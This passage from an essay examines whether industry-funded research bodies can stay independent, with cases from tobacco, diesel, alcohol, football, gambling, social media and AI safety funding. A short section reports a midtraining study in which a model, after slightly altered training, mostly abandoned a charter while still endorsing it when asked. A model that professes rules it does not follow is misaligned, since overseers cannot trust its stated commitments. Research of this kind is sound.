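DuPont promised to accept its panel's findings, and a court held it to that promise. Other funders have promised not to interfere with scientists, but nobody could enforce those promises. American tobacco companies and German car makers set up research bodies, called them independent and used them to serve their own interests. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had sensible rules for keeping donors out of its research, but its own staff bypassed them to get money from alcohol companies. Congressional staff later accused the National Football League of trying to bypass the same kind of rule to block a grant. In Britain, gambling companies decided for themselves how much to give to research until the government introduced a compulsory levy in 2025.

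### The tobacco companies' second channel

By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies sought help from John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

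On paper, the Council for Tobacco Research looked a little like the Health Effects Institute. A board of outside scientists reviewed applications, and SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the council's promise of "complete scientific freedom" to its grantees. (SourceWatch is a wiki, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages for several years.) The promise was partly true. The University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956. In 1998 its student newspaper, the Minnesota Daily, reported that even the council's critics called the board for basic science independent.

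The separation failed for "special projects", which went through a second channel that bypassed the board. Lawyers recommended these projects and the companies approved them, according to findings the Department of Justice (2003) proposed to a federal court. The department discussed the projects together with the development of witnesses, which suggests that some were meant for that purpose.

SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* describes how outside law firms handled the accounts so that the companies could claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with a lawyer secret, even from a court. A company could then publicise a helpful study and leave an unhelpful one in a lawyer's files.

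Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3* reproduces an entry from leaked industry documents for a special project, budgeted at $855,000, on how to measure people's exposure to second-hand smoke. This is a legitimate scientific question, and the Health Effects Institute might have funded work on it. But a regulator could hardly rely on the answer if the companies' lawyers had picked the study and could hide the result.

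Leaks and lawsuits exposed the arrangement. Minnesota sued the companies and the council in 1994, and the plaintiffs tried to break the secrecy by alleging crime or fraud, which attorney-client privilege does not protect. In the federal government's later case, the court quoted a 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's lobbying group. In a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy also included encouraging "objective scientific research".

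Panzer's memo makes the council the clearest case of a body built to mislead. Stricter rules for its scientific board would not have fixed this, because the board's genuine grants helped make the council look respectable, so the remedy was to close it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the companies' 1998 settlement with American states dissolved the council, and that a federal judge barred the companies in 2006 from setting up anything similar.

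### A rigged Beetle and ten monkeys

BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials EUGT, in 2007. All the partners were companies in the same business, and no regulator or environmental group had a share in running it. The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing* quotes a later Volkswagen statement that called EUGT an independent research institute whose members worked as equal partners.

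Evidence that diesel fumes were harmless could have helped the car makers keep European tax breaks for diesel fuel, according to Mother Jones' *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018).

In 2014 the group paid the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, which had run the Health Effects Institute's long rat study, to test exhaust on ten macaques. The monkeys sat in airtight chambers and watched cartoons while they breathed fumes from a recent Volkswagen Beetle or an old Ford pickup. The car makers hoped to prove that the new diesels were much cleaner.

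Volkswagen supplied the Beetle, which had software that reduced its pollution in the laboratory but not on the road. The scientists did not know about the software, according to *10 Monkeys and a Beetle*, the New York Times investigation that brought the experiment to wide attention in January 2018. The details had come out in an American lawsuit against Volkswagen.

Accounts of the result conflict. Fortune (2018) reported that the Beetle had polluted more than the old Ford and that the companies chose not to publish. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that the study was inconclusive. Either way, the experiment could not show what it was meant to show, because the car was rigged to produce much cleaner exhaust in the laboratory than people were breathing on the road.

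An independent laboratory might have been deceived too. Volkswagen had put cheating software in the diesel cars it sold to the public, so scientists who bought their own Beetle from a dealer would also have got a rigged one. To detect the cheating, they would have had to measure the car's exhaust on the road. The Health Effects Institute's rules would have made more difference after the tests, since its contracts require investigators to report all their results, including embarrassing ones.

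The group also paid for a study at Aachen University in which volunteers breathed nitrogen dioxide. None reported ill effects. According to Carsales, the study's director said it showed little of significance, largely because the gas is only a small part of city air pollution.

The companies owned the research group, supplied the car and decided whether anyone would see the results. That is a stronger complaint than the use of monkeys and people, which caused much of the anger in 2018. BioEdge reasonably questioned whether the disgust was well informed. Some of the early American evidence on exhaust came from volunteers with asthma who breathed ozone, and the Health Effects Institute's engine study used hundreds of rats.

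Volkswagen apologised, saying that the scientific methods had been wrong and that it would have been better not to do the study. It also suspended Thomas Steg, who said he would take full responsibility. Diana Kwon reported in *German Carmakers Funded Tests of Diesel Fumes on Monkeys and Humans* that Steg was the company's head of external relations and sustainability, an unusual job for someone answerable for an independent institute's research.

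The car makers had already closed the group in 2017. Its case is less clear than the tobacco council's, because there is no memo like Panzer's showing that its founders meant to deceive anyone, and some of its work appeared in journals. But the group had no real separation from the car makers.

### Selling a trial to the drinks companies

Many studies have found that light drinkers have fewer heart attacks than people who don't drink. A graph of deaths against drinking is often J-shaped, dipping for light drinkers and then climbing. But some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were ill, and counting them as non-drinkers makes drinkers look healthier by comparison. When Kaye Fillmore, Tim Stockwell and colleagues reviewed 54 such studies in 2006, they found no significant difference in mortality in the seven that had avoided this mistake. Oppenheimer and Bayer recount the dispute in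 *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (2019).

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people at random to drink or abstain. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, which is part of NIH, backed one called the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial. It was to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease. Half would have one drink a day and half none, for an average of six years.

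The trial would cost about $100 million, more than the alcohol institute could afford. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged $67.7 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). They gave through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that collects private gifts for the agency. In July 2017 the alcohol institute's director, George Koob, said donors to the foundation had "no leverage whatsoever" over the study.

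Alcohol companies spent many months discussing the design of a trial on moderate drinking and cardiovascular health. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analysed the emails that an NIH inquiry had released. In 2013 two researchers approached Diageo about a trial. Trade associations and other producers soon joined in, and an industry-backed policy centre collected the companies' scientific comments. Executives, officials and researchers held conference calls and met over meals.

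The alcohol industry executives asked how many people would take part, whether the trial would count breast cancers, and how the researchers would communicate bad news. One suggested a narrower age range. Several years before the trial had enrolled anyone, a researcher assured them that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe". Dyer reported in *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018) that officials told executives the study could supply the evidence needed for alcohol "to be recommended as part of a healthy diet".

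Staff at the alcohol institute knew the funding would look bad. In June 2013 they drafted a proposal in which "all attribution of funding would be to NIH grants", with no mention of where the money had come from. The proposal also gave the institute sole control of the design and analysis, a sound rule that the staff did not follow.

The New York Times obtained emails and travel records through freedom of information requests and published its findings in March 2018. NIH then set up its own inquiry, which concluded that staff had steered the grant to a scientist they had already chosen, and that their dealings with the industry appeared to bias the trial's premise towards a benefit.

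### How the design could miss harm

Outside reviewers told the inquiry that the trial had too few people, followed for too short a time, to show much about cancer. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose half the participants were women, with 1,950 drinking and 1,950 abstaining, and 0.3% of the abstainers got breast cancer each year. The abstainers would have about 35 cases in six years. If a daily drink raised the risk by a tenth, the drinkers would have 38 or 39. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in the same direction, about a third of the time.

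The trial's main outcome, which combined several illnesses, also left out heart failure. If a daily drink prevented some heart attacks but caused heart failure in other people, the main result would reflect the benefit but not the harm.

NIH suspended enrolment in May 2018 and ended the trial in June, after its advisory committee voted unanimously to stop it. The beer maker Anheuser-Busch InBev had pulled out a few days earlier, saying the controversy threatened the study's credibility, according to KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study Following Controversy*. Koob now called the trial "irrevocably damaged" (MPR News, 2018). NIH and the companies had spent $15.8 million and enrolled 105 people, about $150,000 per person.

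The researchers stand by the integrity of their decisions. Oppenheimer and Bayer also object to treating the affair simply as companies buying science, because officials had concluded that only a randomised trial could settle an important question and saw no other way to pay for it.

That is a fair account of the officials' motives, but it also explains how the separation failed. The trial could not go ahead without the companies' money, so somebody had to persuade them to fund it. The foundation stood between the companies and the grant, but it did not prevent those earlier conversations. The Health Effects Institute largely avoids this problem through core funding, because a scientist with an idea for a study does not first have to persuade Ford to pay for it.

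The emails are strong evidence that the companies sought and received reassurance, but weaker evidence that a particular request changed the design. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the companies, officials and researchers produced the bias together. The design might have favoured finding a benefit anyway, since the officials and researchers expected one.

In December 2018 NIH issued stricter rules for outside funding, telling staff to consider a partner's mission and the size of the gift. But the alcohol institute's closeness to the industry went beyond this trial. A 2023 study of emails from 2013 to 2020 found that the institute's leaders at times heavily criticised public health researchers in messages to the industry, according to the abstract carried by Movendi International, a group that campaigns against harm from alcohol.

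The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* says that a later review of moderate drinking and health reached no conclusion with high certainty, and that such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial. *Emulation of the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*, an entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a later attempt by Harvard researchers to imitate the cancelled trial with observational data. This is much cheaper than running a trial, but the researchers cannot assign anyone to drink or abstain.

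### The football league and its critic

The same foundation handled a $30 million gift from the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football. The league donated the money in 2012, when it was under pressure over chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. It called the gift unrestricted, and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, insisted that NIH would decide how to spend it, according to 6abc's *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*. The first $12 million went to two research groups in 2013.

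The dispute began in 2015, after NIH awarded a major CTE study to a Boston University researcher who had criticised the league. That December the sports broadcaster ESPN reported that the league had a veto over projects and had used it to keep its money out of the study. A spokesman told Fortune (2015) that the league had no veto and that NIH made all the funding decisions. The foundation said that the league had been willing to contribute money, but that the study would be fully funded without it.

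In May 2016 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published a report by Democratic staff. Pallone said the league had used its gift as leverage "to steer funding away from one of its critics", even though its agreement with NIH gave it no say in choosing grantees. He also blamed the foundation for failing to act as a proper intermediary.

The league's own website covered the accusations and the reply in *House Report*. A spokesman said the league had raised concerns about the study and possible conflicts of interest through the appropriate channels. He complained that Pallone's staff had accused doctors who advised the league without speaking to them. Republicans asked for a review of the report's claims because the controversy had damaged the reputations of leading brain experts.

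Pallone's report came from one political party, but the league did not dispute that it had objected to the study. The argument was about whether the league was entitled to object. If Pallone described the agreement correctly, it was not, even if its concerns were reasonable.

A donor should be able to report a real conflict of interest, but not to officials who are waiting for its next payment, as these officials were. In July 2017, four Democrats on the committee complained that the league still had not paid $18 million of its pledge (WGBH, 2017). If the league had paid everything at the start, its objections would have had less influence.

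The safeguard partly worked, since the Boston team kept its grant. But the study was funded with public money rather than the league's, and other researchers may have concluded that criticising the league would hurt their chances of getting its funding.

NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017. It said it would welcome another donation if the terms left it "broad latitude" over which research to support. The NFL instead announced other uses for the remaining $16.3 million. It committed $7.65 million to a Defense Department programme on concussion in student athletes and military cadets, and the same amount to a head-injury study at 18 American sites. NIH's institute on ageing got an unrestricted $2.25 million, including an extra $1 million from the league.

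These were established projects with government funding and peer review, so the league could reasonably say that the money went to good science. But the league had chosen most of the recipients itself, although the original gift had left that choice to NIH.

### Making gambling companies pay

Britain's old system for funding gambling research left much more to the companies. The Gambling Commission, which licenses them, required each one to contribute every year to at least one organisation working on research, education or treatment. But companies could choose how much to give and which organisations to support. The charity GambleAware used their donations to commission much of the research.

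An organisation that depends on donations has a reason to avoid upsetting its donors, even if none of them ever complains. This does not prove that a company changed a finding, and the government did not allege that one had when it explained the reform in *Statutory gambling levy* (2025). The government promised funding that would be larger, more reliable and more trusted.

A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out. The rate is 1.1% for most online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and as little as 0.1% for some smaller activities. An online casino with a yield of £100 million therefore owes £1.1 million a year and cannot withhold the money if it dislikes the research.

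The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20%, or about £24 million, to research. A small part of the research money goes to the Gambling Commission for studies related to its own work. The rest goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding agency, which has taken over GambleAware's role in commissioning research. The UKRI programme runs from 2025 to 2030, with an average budget of £20 million a year.

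UKRI launched a gambling harms research network in May 2026, with 19 partnerships around the country and a central Evidence Centre. The universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea and King's College London run the centre, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. The partnerships start with small grants, such as the £150,000 a St Andrews team received for one year to prepare a bid for a four-year project worth £5 million, according to the University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms*. Heather Wardle, who leads the Evidence Centre, called the new funding a "vital reset" in Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*.

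Gambling companies can no longer reward or punish a research group by moving their donations, and UKRI does not allow licence holders who pay the levy to receive its grants. But it has not excluded them completely, because its call for partnerships allowed some collaboration with businesses where the research required it. UKRI clarified that its definition of a business partner covered all industries, not just gambling. The campaigner Will Prochaska welcomed the clarification in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* but said that the call could still allow partners who took gambling money and might want to steer the work.

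A complete ban would also have a drawback, because gambling companies hold detailed records of how their customers bet, and researchers may need those records to find out which products do the most harm. Even when a company cannot choose the study, it can make the research difficult by refusing to share its data.

The levy also gives the government more power over research funding. The Gambling Commission collects the money under the direction of ministers, and a future government could change the rates or the research share. The government has its own financial interest, because it taxes gambling. UKRI's peer review limits ministers' influence over individual studies, but not over the size of the budget.

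The gambling levy gives companies much less reason to accept the findings than the Health Effects Institute does. Car makers pay by choice and have a say in who sits on the institute's board, so they find it awkward to call its research biased. Gambling companies are required by law to pay and have no equivalent say, so they could dismiss an unwelcome study as the work of a government that wanted tighter rules.

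## Has joint funding been tried for research on social media and AI?

Gambling companies can hamper a study by refusing to share their customers' records. Social media and AI companies can hamper much more of the research on their products by withholding data or access. Scientists who distrusted a car maker's figures could measure air pollution themselves, as the Harvard team did in its six cities. But only Facebook knows what its news feed showed each user, and outsiders cannot examine an AI model that its maker has not released.

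The Health Effects Institute has a contractual right to its investigators' data, but this would not help if only the sponsor had the data. Even if an independent committee chose an excellent study, the sponsor could stop it by not providing the data.

Foundations paid for one of the two big attempts to study Facebook from outside and Facebook paid for the other, so neither was jointly funded by government and industry. In AI, a British programme called the Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists.

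### Social Science One and the missing data

In spring 2018 Facebook faced a scandal because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That April, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched Social Science One, which was meant to let academics study Facebook's effect on elections. American foundations with quite different politics, including the Hewlett and Charles Koch foundations, paid for the research so that Facebook would not have to.

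A few senior academics signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook had and gave up the right to publish on it themselves. Other researchers could then apply for data and grants. Their applications went through outside peer review, and they could publish without Facebook's approval. Formally, Facebook had less influence than the Health Effects Institute's sponsors, who have a say in choosing the board.

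But Facebook still had to hand over the data, and by August 2019 it had not delivered most of what it had promised. The foundations threatened to pull out. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, nearly two years after the launch. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, and Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what any one person had done.

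The noise made the data much less useful for studying small groups. For example, if it typically shifted a count by 200 (an invented number), the count would be off by 0.4% for a link that 50,000 people viewed, but by two-thirds for a link that 300 people viewed.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had also left out about half of its American users, the ones with no clear political leaning. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data did not match a report the company had just published. Without that report, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for years, because no outside auditor could trace the figures back to Facebook's records.

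Facebook had reason to be careful, because Cambridge Analytica had got its data from an app built by a university researcher. Limiting data to academic use was therefore little guarantee against misuse. Still, outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to privacy concerns and how much to reluctance.

### The 2020 election study

For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook let academics help design experiments on its users. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both led committees at Social Science One, recruited the other outside researchers. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, paid for the research but did not pay the academics. They had "full operational and intellectual independence", according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

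Andrew Guess, a lead author, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) that the academics had helped decide what data to collect, what to ask participants and how to design the experiments. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But Meta's employees controlled the raw data.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested what happened when consenting users saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm picked. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment, in which removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks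 had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the project as an independent observer. He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but did not think it a model for future collaborations, because it was "independence by permission", a phrase he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Meta had granted the academics their freedom and could decline to do so next time.

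Wagner thought Meta had mostly kept its promises, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reported. But he also said Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and had pushed to finish those papers first. That could leave the public thinking that Facebook did little harm and needed no new rules, he suggested in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*

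A later paper did report an effect, finding that people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election took less part in politics, mainly online. Meta could accept that finding too, since it suggests that its platforms encourage political participation.

### When the news feed changed

In September 2024 the journal Science published a letter from Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues about the feed experiment. Facebook had taken emergency measures around the election to make misinformation less prominent, and some of them changed the news feed during the experiment. Bagchi's team estimated that the changes cut users' exposure to untrustworthy news sources by at least 24%.

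For part of the experiment, then, the researchers compared the newest-first feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less material from untrustworthy sources than usual. They found that newest-first users saw about two-thirds more of this material than the comparison group. If the emergency measures cut the comparison group's exposure by 24% throughout, the normal algorithm would have shown that group 1.32 times as much (1 ÷ 0.76), and the newest-first group would have seen only about 27% more than that (1.67 ÷ 1.32 = 1.27). This probably overcorrects, because the measures did not last for the whole experiment.

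Guess and his co-authors stood by their results. The press had reported some of Facebook's emergency measures at the time, so Facebook had not completely hidden them. The finding that attitudes hardly changed does not depend on the two-thirds figure, though a normal feed might have affected attitudes more.

Still, a sponsor had changed what was being studied partway through, a kind of control that car makers never had over the air in Steubenville. Nobody outside the company could reverse the change or measure its exact effect.

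The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal way to get certain data from the largest platforms, so they depend less on a company's goodwill. It does not let them run experiments on a platform's users.

### The AI companies' fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research on the risks of advanced AI, none of it from governments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed as founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Four philanthropic donors also gave money, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the philanthropic money was not entirely separate from the industry.

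An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. That December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 organisations had received more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process", but it did not name the reviewers. They may well have been independent, but a sceptic has little reason to assume so.

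The fund has supported useful work, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio helped develop to find out whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). A company might not welcome a high score on such a test, though it would have its own reasons to want to know the result.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would create a pooled fund for outside assessors of AI systems and cites Meridian's original role as a precedent. According to the proposal, separate management would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. The car makers had the same problem after their 1953 pact. A weakness of the plan is that an outside manager can close, as Meridian did, and leave the sponsors in charge. The Health Effects Institute is less exposed to this risk because it has its own board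 and staff.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The project started with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth.

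UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its backers, along with Canadian and Australian government bodies and several philanthropic funders. Some of the support is computing time, which can cost as much as employing the researchers.

More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. AISI staff, called research sponsors, reviewed the initial ideas, and 101 applicants went through to the next stage. The sponsors then helped those applicants improve their proposals, but could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions because they might have favoured projects they had worked on. A selection board made the funding decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

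This resembles the Health Effects Institute's procedure, with the large exception that the institute's sponsors may not review applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". It is unclear whether any AI company used this right, or how much its scores would count.

OpenAI probably had little effect on which projects were chosen in the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money paid for more of the projects that had already passed review and did not influence the selection. That is a decent safeguard, but it works only for a sponsor that joins after the projects have been reviewed, and Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start.

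The funders also pool less of their money than the headline figure suggests. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes how CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed its $1 million to four Canadian projects. For-profit applicants may get venture capital instead of a grant, which gives the investor a stake in the company. Publication rules vary with the source of the money, and an investor might want to keep a commercially valuable result private.

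Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, is one of the UK AISI advisers who guide the project's research priorities. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant. The advisers do not appear to choose grants, and the Health Effects Institute discourages its own committee members from applying for its money but does not forbid it. The project would still do better to publish how it handled the conflict of interest.

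### An awkward early result

One of the first results, from September 2026, is about alignment midtraining, a training method that AI companies have promoted. The method gives a model large numbers of documents about how it should behave before it learns specific tasks. Anthropic's researchers had published encouraging results earlier in the year. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the effect lasts.

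Researchers trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when asked, it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

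That last detail matters for safety testing because someone who only talked to the two models would have had trouble telling them apart. The team also found that the method helped only moderately with rules the practice examples had not covered, raising compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one model.

This is modest evidence that company money did not soften the findings, but it is only one paper, and its experiments used an invented trading game and openly available models. Baines and colleagues had to base their method on public information, and they accept that it may not match what the leading companies do. A company could therefore reply that its version works better, and only the company could show whether that was true.

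Access matters more for some questions than for others. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he used to think most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work needs a company's largest training runs or the inner workings of its newest models, but mathematical theory, for instance, mostly does not. The Alignment Project funded a good deal of that kind of research, including work by economists and physicists.

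Irving and others from AISI's alignment team have left to start a non-profit called Resolution, which aims to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. They decided against joining an AI company partly because it is easier to speak out from outside one if they find only obstacles. But they expect some of the most advanced models to stay unreleased for long periods, and companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security.

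The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. In February AISI said a new round would open in the summer, but by August it described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" on its website. It still expects to offer other academic grants. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors, by contrast, commit for five years at a time.

### Seeing inside without joint funding

METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, instead gets access by reviewing companies' own safety claims, sometimes using material the public cannot see. In spring 2026 it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and said it would publish another review if the changes affected its opinions.

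A reviewer with this kind of access can check a company's claims against evidence that outsiders never see. But readers have to trust the reviewer's account of that evidence, much as they had to trust Krewski's team's account of the Six Cities records.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit for the companies' models. Anthropic therefore could not punish METR for a harsh review by cutting a grant, but it could decline to show METR the next set of documents.

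## What makes people on all sides trust such a body?

METR avoids the funding effect by refusing AI companies' money. A jointly funded body accepts company money and tries to remove the money's influence. Whether it succeeds depends on how strong the funding effect is and how it works.

### How much does the payer matter?

The best measurements come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers and compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of its maker's studies would.

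The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the gap. Company studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, pointed out at a workshop that results matter most for health guidelines (National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023)).

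Tamar Oostrom, an economist, looked for the cause in trials of psychiatric drugs. According to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, the drug company Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials comparing them that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of three with other funding. The difference is striking, but the number of trials is small. If funding made no difference, three trials drawn at random from the 17 would include at most one win for Effexor about 12% of the time.

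Across Oostrom's wider set of trials, differences in length, dosage and patients explained little of the funding effect. She told Drug Discovery News that most of the effect came from publication bias. If that holds in other fields, requiring every result to be published should remove much of the effect, whoever funds the research.

Sharing the cost of research may weaken industry's influence on the findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. But companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they are confident in the product, which would produce the same pattern.

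The closest test of pooled funding comes from research on mobile phones. Huss, Egger and colleagues reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to phone-like radiation in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (2006), and counted how many reported at least one statistically significant effect, such as an effect on brain waves or memory.

| Funding | Experiments | Reported an effect | Blinded both volunteers and assessors |
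|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 33% | 8% |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 71% | 57% |
| Public or charity | 11 | 82% | 27% |
| Not reported | 22 | 77% | 14% |

The industry figure is suspiciously low. A typical industry experiment reported 17 or 18 outcomes. If phones had no effect and the outcomes were independent, nearly 60% of such experiments would find at least one "significant" result by chance. Outcomes within an experiment are usually related, so the expected share would be lower, but the gap is consistent with some unwelcome results going unpublished.

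Experiments with mixed funding came much closer to the publicly funded ones in how often they reported an effect, and they had the best methods overall. That is encouraging, but there were only 14. Their odds of reporting an effect were 0.56 times those of the public experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 3.8, so the true difference could be large in either direction. Huss and colleagues also warned that public funding is not necessarily a neutral standard, because researchers who expect harm may be more likely to receive it.

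In both reviews, "mixed" means that a company and someone else paid, whether or not a committee kept the company away from the findings. *Moral jeopardy, conflicts of interest and the integrity of public health research* says the effects of different funding arrangements should become clearer as research on them grows.

### What the public thinks of a company partner

Ordinary people seem to give joint research little credit. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 American adults about a planned study of trans fats. Each person read about one of 15 combinations of partners, drawn from Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a non-governmental organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair they expected the research to be, considering, for example,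 whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings.

Including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points. The non-governmental organisation raised it by 0.41, and the government agency made no clear difference. In a second experiment, with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.73 and the non-governmental organisation raised it by 0.27.

Kellogg's with the government agency was the combination most like the Health Effects Institute. In the first experiment it scored 4.17, between Kellogg's alone (3.64) and the agency alone (4.91). Kellogg's with the non-governmental organisation scored 4.18. Each group had only about 30 people, and neither pairing scored reliably higher than Kellogg's alone.

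Besley and colleagues then asked 222 more people to explain their views. When Kellogg's took part, 77% of the answers included something negative, compared with 28% when it did not. But 30% of the people who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check, which is much like the institute's own reasoning.

A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested safeguards directly. In its first experiment, with 1,263 people, replacing the non-governmental organisation with Kellogg's as the university's partner lowered ratings by 1.02 points. A rule keeping the partners at arm's length from the university's researchers restored 0.42 points, about two-fifths of the loss, and an independent advisory board restored 0.28. A promise of open data added 0.17, which could have been chance.

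The second experiment, with 1,076 people, tested combinations of the safeguards. Using two or three did no better than using one, and every version with Kellogg's scored below every version without it. Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, has suggested that universities and governments co-fund and co-manage research with industry to protect trust in science (ANU Reporter (2024)). These experiments suggest that such an arrangement would not by itself gain the public's trust.

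The participants were judging a short description of an imaginary project, though, with no past findings to consider. The experiments also did not test whether people trust research more when the company and the agency funding it jointly are known opponents, which is the main reason for believing the institute.

In a US survey described in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information, but 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. A duty to publish addresses that worry, if people hear about it and believe it.

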